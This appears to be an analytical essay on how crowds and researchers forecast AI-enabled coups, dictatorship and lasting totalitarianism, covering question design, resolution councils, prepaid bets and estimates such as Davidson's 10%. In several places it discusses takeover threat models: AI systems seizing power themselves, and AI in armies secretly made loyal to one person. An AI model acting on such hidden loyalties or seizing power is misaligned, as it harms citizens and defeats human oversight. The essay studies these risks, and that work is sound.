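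Some evidence suggests that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this extends to forecasts for 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters, the less worried group, were about as accurate as experts on these questions, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters' numbers in his work on biological risks, but he wrote it before these results came out.

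None of the tournament's headline results concerns totalitarianism, because its main risk questions are about how many people die. One of its lesser-known questions may concern political freedom, but the extinction forecasts can't be used as forecasts of tyranny.

### A forecast of opinions that became a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose a scenario of rapid AI progress as the closest match to the world. LEAP's first report presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match that scenario, which is not what members were asked.

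The difference can be large, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid, and 20% would choose it even if it wasn't. The share she expects is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

LEAP scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is 35%, even though she believes 23%. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

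One can also work backwards from an expert's answer to her own probability of rapid progress. If an expert with these views of the panel answered 23%, her own probability would be about 5%. If she instead expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it was true and 5% when it was false, her probability would be about 21%. Converting the published average into a probability therefore requires knowing how accurate each expert expects the panel to be.

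It is also unclear which question people answered. The full question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it. After criticism from Yarrow Bouchard and titotal, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But we still don't know how people who misunderstood the question would have answered it if they had understood it.

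The institute asked in this way so that it could score the forecasts by counting experts' votes in 2030, even though the experts may disagree about how rapid progress has been. It also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted much of this but recommended also asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, because someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" might think that rapid progress has an even chance, or might think that the panel will answer at random.

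Answers to a similar question about tyranny would also depend on how freely forecasters expected the panel to speak. Suppose a forecaster gives an American dictatorship a 10% chance by 2040, and expects 5% of the panel to report one even if there isn't one. If she thinks 90% would recognise a real dictatorship and say so, her best forecast of the share reporting one is 13.5%. If she thinks fear would reduce that 90% to 20%, her best forecast is 6.5%. A falling forecast could therefore mean that the danger had receded, or that forecasters expected the panel to be too frightened to speak.

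### Judges named in advance

Metaculus uses Resolution Councils, named judges who can rule on vague questions, only for questions it thinks could be among the top 1% by impact. Councils suit questions about tyranny because a careful ruler could avoid meeting a fixed list of criteria, while a group of political scientists could look at the whole situation and decide that the country had become a dictatorship.

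Having several judges also makes it harder to corrupt the result through bribes or threats. Suppose a council of five decides by majority, and each judge independently has an 80% chance of remaining free to rule honestly. There is then a 94% chance that at least three can do so. If each judge's chance falls to 40%, the chance that at least three can falls to 32%, which is worse than relying on one judge. Judges who live under the same government are likely to lose their freedom together, so choosing them from different countries matters more than adding a sixth or seventh, though it would not protect against a world government.

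Metaculus can replace an unavailable council member. This is sensible when a judge retires, but it could help a government that has imprisoned a judge and can influence the choice of replacement. Question writers could reduce this danger by naming foreign substitutes in advance.

Another weakness is that evidence may emerge after a ruling. Metaculus can reverse a ruling that was wrong given the information available at the time, but its rules don't clearly cover later evidence, such as leaked proof of a secret takeover. For a gradual seizure of power, a council could instead publish a judgement every year. Its early rulings would be on record before anyone had much power to change them, and a sudden change in its tone or membership would be a warning.

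### Bets paid in advance

Forecasters who expect no reward after a disaster have a reason to understate how likely it is. Lehmann gives the extreme case of an adviser who is paid only if a firm survives the quarter, so she does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy.

In a prepaid bet, the sceptic pays the worried person now, who repays a larger sum at the deadline if the disaster hasn't happened. If it has, she owes nothing and has had years to spend the money.

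Let S be the payment now, R the repayment, and d the value today of a dollar at the deadline. A worried person who gives the disaster a probability of p expects to gain if S is more than (1 − p)dR. A sceptic who gives it a probability of q expects to gain if S is less than (1 − q)dR. The bet is fair to someone whose probability is

1 − S / (dR)

For example, the sceptic pays $100 now in return for $150 in ten years, and both could earn 3% a year elsewhere. The repayment is worth about $112 today, so the break-even probability is about 10%. If two people who understand the terms agree to the bet, one presumably thinks the chance is above 10% and the other thinks it is below.

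But a prepaid bet is also a loan, in this case at about 4% a year. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at 8% should accept it even if she thinks a dictatorship is impossible. The sceptic, meanwhile, risks not being repaid. If he sees a 20% chance of that, the expected repayment is worth only $89 today, and he should refuse even if he is certain that democracy will survive. Prepaid bets therefore work best between people who trust each other and have similar access to credit.

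A sceptic can bet against a catastrophe by paying a worried person now, on the condition that she repays him later if it doesn't happen. Such bets suit extinction better than tyranny. Nobody can demand repayment after extinction, but after a takeover the worried person may still be alive, and a court controlled by the new rulers could find that no dictatorship exists and order her to pay. Suppose she thinks a takeover has a 10% chance of happening, and that a court would then rule honestly only 20% of the time. She would expect a takeover to free her from repayment only 2% of the time, which is also the chance she would give an ordinary forecasting question of resolving Yes if it could be falsely resolved No at the same rate. Two friends could avoid the courts by agreeing to settle privately, but the sceptic would still have to admit that he had lost, perhaps in a country where saying so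 was dangerous.

### Questions that resolve while institutions still work

Early indicators are nearer events that should change people's view of a distant one. Conditional trees are one way to choose them. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

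The same approach could work for tyranny. Forecasters could predict whether an army will deploy robots that obey illegal orders, whether a government will ignore a final court ruling, or whether an AI company will refuse outside audits for hidden loyalties. Courts, journalists and foreign researchers could answer such questions long before anyone had enough power to silence them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that the most useful forecasters are likely to be those who update quickly over short ranges and guide small, timely policy changes, rather than those with a long view.

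Scoring a forecast of a warning sign doesn't score the forecast of tyranny itself. Suppose a forecaster gives a warning sign a 30% chance of appearing by 2030. She thinks tyranny has a 20% chance if the sign appears and a 2% chance if it doesn't, so her overall forecast of tyranny is 7.4%. Another forecaster also gives the sign a 30% chance, but thinks tyranny has a 1% chance either way. Both will get the same score in 2030, although the first forecaster's probability of tyranny is more than seven times the second's. Whether the sign appears can help the first forecaster update her forecast of tyranny, but it doesn't show whether she was right to treat the sign as a warning.

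A question that relies on a foreign index may be safer than one that relies on a national statistics office, which could fail sooner. Question writers can also override Metaculus' practice of replacing a source that has closed. For example, a question about press freedom could resolve Yes if the government bans the organisation that measures it. The rule would have to distinguish a ban from ordinary bankruptcy, and someone outside the country would have to decide which had occurred.

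Early indicators are most useful when power shifts slowly and in public. They would give little warning of hidden loyalties in an army's AI systems, because courts might keep ruling and newspapers might keep publishing until someone used those loyalties.

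## How the crowd numbers compare with researchers' estimates

Few researchers have published a probability for AI-enabled tyranny. The published estimates cover very different events, from a coup in the United States to a world dictatorship that lasts a thousand years. Unlike crowd forecasters, these researchers don't have to guess how a platform will resolve a question, but they also lose nothing if their numbers are wrong.

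### Tom Davidson's 10%

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the number "very made up". He thought AI systems were about as likely to seize power for themselves.

Davidson thinks some of the conditions for a coup are fairly likely: a handful of companies will develop superintelligence, their chief executives will face few effective checks, and those executives will want somewhat more power than they have. He is less sure that someone would do something flagrant, such as secretly making AI systems loyal to himself. He is also less sure that the plan would then work, because an automated army might run on hundreds of different AI systems that one company would struggle to control. He suggested about 40% for each of these two steps, which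 gives 16% for both. A total of 10% then implies about a 63% chance that the likelier conditions all hold. He wondered whether 10% was too low, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the total would be 19%.

In his introduction to Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, another podcast host, Nathan Labenz, puts Davidson's estimate at roughly 10% over the next 30 years, up from perhaps 2% without AI, but names no country. The interview first appeared as Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), which also covers a five-year estimate that Labenz leaves out.

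If the 30-year figure is about the United States, one can compare it with the 2% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave in January 2025 to a successful American coup before 2040. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over 30 years would be about 5% over the first 15, and Davidson's figure without AI would be about 1% over the same period, so the crowd's 2% falls between the two. But the risk is unlikely to be the same every year, since Labenz reports that Davidson expects most of it in the period when AI is extremely powerful and safeguards are still weak.

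Different definitions of "coup" could also explain the whole gap between 5% and 2%. Davidson includes executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on his power one by one, as in Venezuela. The Metaculus question requires news organisations to report a successful coup, and they might never do so if a president took ten years to gain control of the courts. The difference in definitions matters even more for China. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at "very large risk" because their rulers already hold so much power, while Metaculus forecasters gave China a 1% chance of a coup before 2040. Both could be right, because a ruler can use AI to increase his own power without overthrowing a government.

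Davidson gives a much larger number for an intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI systems compresses decades of progress into a few years. *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* quotes him as seeing "perhaps around a 50 percent chance within the next five years". This is not a forecast of a coup, which would need several more steps.

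Rose Hadshar, another co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, gives no number. In her profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours, she calls the probability "high enough to be very concerning". In a December 2025 interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked her how likely such a concentration was to be irreversible. Hadshar gave reasons it might last. A single global power would have no rivals to defeat or outcompete it, and several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent deal dividing the world's resources.

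Her main worry would also be hard to turn into a forecasting question. In the American scenario she described to Qureshi, elections continue, but political parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems. Nobody has a job, so voters back whoever offers the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. A question about a coup, a suspended constitution or a closed parliament would probably resolve No.

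### Totalitarianism that lasts

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a rough calculation for the next century. It puts the chance that technology makes entrenchment possible at 25%, the chance that somebody then tries at 25%, and the chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed at 5%:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%

The result depends heavily on the last step, whose probability 80,000 Hours says could be much higher or lower. If it were 50% instead of 5%, the total would be about 3%. If "rivals" means other countries, this step also excludes a dictator who entrenches himself in one large country without dominating the others. 80,000 Hours suggests that such a dictatorship may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. The 0.3% is therefore better read as the estimated chance of global domination than of permanent dictatorship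 of any kind.

Bryan Caplan's estimate, which 80,000 Hours quotes, looks much higher. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. But at a constant rate, 5% over ten centuries is only about 0.5% per century:

1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.5%

The two estimates nearly agree when compared over the same time horizon. This agreement is only weak support for either, because the danger should vary greatly over time if it depends on technology that arrives this century.

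Caplan also said he would raise his estimate to 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1% if the number didn't fall at all. If genetic screening for personality became cheap, he would raise his estimate to 10% under extensive government regulation, but lower it to 3% if parents remained free to choose.

Caplan's 25% can be used to connect world government with tyranny, which the Metaculus question doesn't do. Multiplying it by the crowd's 7% chance of a single government over most of the world by 2100 gives 1.75%, more than five times the 80,000 Hours figure. This is probably too high for the coming century, because Caplan's estimate allows a thousand years for a totalitarian world government to emerge, and because a government with 80% of the world's people and output could still have free neighbours.

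### A 6% with little in it about authoritarian rule

A 2023 entry to an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, estimated the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. It gave a 5.7% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe caused by people losing control of an AGI. For catastrophes without loss of control, it gave a 6.0% chance of an unrecoverable one and a 10.9% chance of a recoverable one.

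The last two figures cover at least eight dangers, only one of which is dictatorship. The others include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, and the slow erosion of values by competition. The entry gives no separate probability for totalitarianism, and its detailed arguments about catastrophes without loss of control concern pandemics and nuclear war.

The entry's 6.0% is even less likely to cover dictatorship because the calculation starts from population loss. It uses two Metaculus forecasts from May 2023: a 38% chance that the world's population falls by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying them gives 17%. Dividing by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives about 26%, which the entry then splits using its own judgements about competition, the speed of AI progress and other factors. Unrecoverable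 catastrophes without loss of control receive 23% of the total, or 6.0%, and recoverable ones receive 42%, or 10.9%.

The calculation starts with mass deaths, so the 26% excludes any dictatorship that kept nearly everyone alive. Read strictly, the 6.0% and 10.9% include authoritarian rule only if at least a tenth of humanity also dies. The share that concerns authoritarian rule is therefore unknown but probably small.

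### Two conversions

The table pairs each estimate with the closest crowd question, although some of the pairs aren't very close.

| Respondents | Event | Horizon | Condition | Estimate | Nearest crowd question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, on AXRP | AI-enabled coup in the United States | Not stated | None | 10% | Successful US coup before 2040, Metaculus: 2% (January 2025) |
| Davidson, according to Cognitive Revolution | AI-enabled coup, country not stated | 30 years | None | About 10% | US dictatorship by 2100, Manifold: 26% (14 traders, November 2025) |
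| Hadshar | Extreme power concentration | Not stated | None | No number | Singleton by 2050, Metaculus: 33% (59 forecasters, November 2025) |
| 80,000 Hours | Totalitarian regime gains a decisive advantage and entrenches itself | About a century | None | 0.3% | One government over 80% of the world by 2100, Metaculus: 7% (147 forecasters, September 2025) |
| Caplan | Totalitarian world government that lasts 1,000 years | Emerges within 1,000 years | None | 5% | Same question: 7% |
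| Contest entry, 2023 | Unrecoverable catastrophe without loss of control of AGI | 2100 in the main inputs, 1,000 years in the definition | AGI by 2070 | 6.0% | Same question: 6% (145 forecasters, December 2024) |

The researchers' numbers are higher than some of the crowd's and lower than others. Davidson's 10% is above the crowd's 2% for an American coup but below its 26% for an American dictatorship. The dictatorship question covers any cause and has a much later deadline.

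The match in the last row is the most misleading, because the two figures measure different things. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 6% chance of one government ruling most of the world, and the contest entry gave a 6.0% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe. A peaceful world federation would count only towards the Metaculus figure, while a nuclear war that AI made more likely could count only towards the contest figure. The contest figure also assumes AGI by 2070. Multiplying it by the entry's own 65% chance of that gives 3.9%, before adding the chance of a catastrophe without AGI.

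The second conversion concerns the 6% chance that an AI company will be a military power five years after AGI, which assumes that AGI arrives and humans survive it. If this condition has a 70% chance of being met, and one ignores routes that don't involve AGI, the overall chance is

0.70 × 0.06 = 4.2%

The 4.2% figure assumes a 70% chance of AGI. A 50% chance would give 3%, and a 90% chance would give 5.4%. The 4.2% is the better number to compare with Davidson's 10% because neither is conditional on AGI. However, the two estimates cover different events. A company could stage a coup through secretly loyal systems in the national army without becoming a military power itself, or it could build an army with the government's approval and never attempt a coup.

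### Catastrophes that leave people alive

Some of the best-known AI risk estimates leave out dictatorship because of how they define a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023, for example, the 11 concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

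For this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. In a collapse, either world output would stay below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its 2022 level, or the population would stay below a million. Either condition had to begin before 2100 and last for a million years. A permanent dictatorship that killed half of humanity would therefore not count unless it also met one of these conditions.

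In an online discussion of the project, a reader estimated that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. He thought the economy would probably grow after a takeover and that whoever was in charge would keep some people alive. He added that totalitarian lock-in without an AI takeover probably wouldn't cause an economic collapse or a tiny population either. He suggested asking instead whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to.

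One of the project's researchers replied that the team had wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia, but after interviewing experts they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for resolving that part. Advisers who were concerned about the risk thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of it. The team therefore left out dictatorship because it was hard to operationalize, not because anyone had judged it unlikely.

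The reader's test would need changes to cover human rulers. Many dictators can already have their citizens killed or tortured, so a question about lasting global tyranny would also have to specify how many people live under the regime and whether anyone could remove it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including very low self-reported well-being and major falls in population. The concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, whereas their estimates on the narrower question had differed more than a hundredfold. Both the definition and the deadline had changed, so the result doesn't show which of them narrowed the gap. The wider definition also covers dictatorship only partly. It would exclude a dictatorship whose people were comfortable but had no political rights, and it could miss one whose people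 were too frightened to report their misery in a survey.

### Why researchers and crowds might disagree

Almost nobody has asked researchers and crowds the same question about AI and tyranny. The exception is the question on administrative disempowerment, where experts answered 37% and superforecasters 16%. Most of the evidence on why such groups disagree comes from forecasts of extinction.

Selection probably explains a good part of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute deliberately chose people who disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, suggested the concerned experts. Published estimates also come from people who chose to write about the risk. Suppose that 90% of AI researchers put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at 1% and the other 10% put it at 10%. If only the second group publishes, readers will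 see an estimate of 10%, although the average across all the researchers is 1.9%.

Selection can't fully explain the gap, because the experts in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were also far more worried than the superforecasters. In the comments on the institute's summary, a superforecaster argued that the case for AI risk is weaker because careful people had twice spent many hours on the arguments and hardly moved. A participant in the collaboration answered that the institute had picked those superforecasters because they were sceptical. This makes the evidence weaker, but it still counts, since even a confirmed sceptic could have moved from 0.1% to 2%. The sceptics' median rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

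Forecasting skill is harder to assess. Superforecasters earned their name mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute summary said that several concerned participants had records at least as good. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a track record can't show who is right about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on about one event in a hundred, and only slightly. The number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows with 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, where ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster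 will give. With ε at 1%, that is around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

This matters for the 0.3% estimate for stable totalitarianism but much less for the gap between the 2% and 10% estimates for American coups. If the true chance were 2%, a forecaster who said 2% would usually beat one who said 10% on the Brier score after about 50 independent cases, but there aren't 50 comparable cases of democracies with armies run by AI.

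Knowledge of AI explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a 90% chance of AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. The groups differed much more on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. They also disagreed about how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute expected one of its best questions resolving by 2030 to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, so a better understanding of near-term AI progress would probably leave most of it.

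The sceptics' general outlook might not make them as doubtful about tyranny as about extinction. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Dictatorship, unlike human extinction, has many precedents. 80,000 Hours notes that about half of all countries are autocracies and that about a third of the world's people lived under communist regimes in the mid-1980s. A sceptic who relies on history could therefore accept a serious risk of dictatorship in any one country while doubting that a regime could rule the whole world or last for ever.

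Incentives could make the two groups' estimates differ, but there is little evidence that they do. A Metaculus forecaster who expects a takeover to go unrecorded can get the best score by lowering her forecast, while a researcher in an interview has no such incentive. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a high estimate of AI risk can signal commitment to the cause in the AI safety community. But a researcher who wants governments to listen might avoid a number that sounds alarmist.

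Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules lead uncertain forecasters to give higher probabilities, because the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of zero so heavily when the event happens. This is less of a bias than it sounds. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. Although that is fifty times the lower figure, it is the correct probability given what she knows.

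### Whether governments should use such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to justify policy, though they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. A forecaster can defend a probability with data on similar past events, a tested theory, or a good record on comparable questions. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids, because small impacts are common and physics links an asteroid's size to the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of human extinction from AI have none of the three. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor think a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on such estimates, since reasonable people can reject them.

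The objection applies to some estimates about tyranny more than others. Past coups and failed democracies give some basis for a figure like Davidson's 2% without AI. The extra eight percentage points for AI have no such basis, and neither does any probability that a regime will last a thousand years. The argument about freedom is also weaker here, because some of the proposed safeguards restrict rulers instead of citizens. A law that stops a president from ordering robots to break the law doesn't take away ordinary people's rights. Requiring audits of private AI companies does restrict those companies, so it needs a stronger justification.

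The best reply came from a reader of the essay, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate existential risk, it is also hard to be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why governments shouldn't also check that their policies would help if the risk were high.

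Governments can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number, because any decision about a costly safeguard implies a view of the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs C and removes a share s of the risk of an event that would do damage L. It is worth its cost if the probability p is greater than

C / (sL)

If a dictatorship would do $10 trillion of damage and a safeguard removes a tenth of the risk, the safeguard is worth $3 billion as long as the probability of dictatorship is above 0.3%. Someone who believes the crowd's 2% and someone who believes Davidson's 10% should therefore both support it. If the safeguard costs $30 billion, the threshold rises to 3%, and only the person who believes Davidson's estimate should support it. Rough probabilities are good enough for deciding on cheap safeguards, but decisions about expensive ones can depend on estimates that are hard to defend.

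Even a reliable forecast might be the wrong number to use in this formula. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a policy decision requires an estimate of the risk without the policy, but forecasters of AI catastrophe rarely say which precautions they assume. The 80,000 Hours estimate is low partly because the organization expects people to try hard to stop a would-be dictator. If that effort cuts his chance of success from 20% to 5%, the overall risk without it would be 1.25% rather than 0.3%. A government that decided against precautions because of the 0.3% figure would underestimate the risk, since the figure assumes that people take them.
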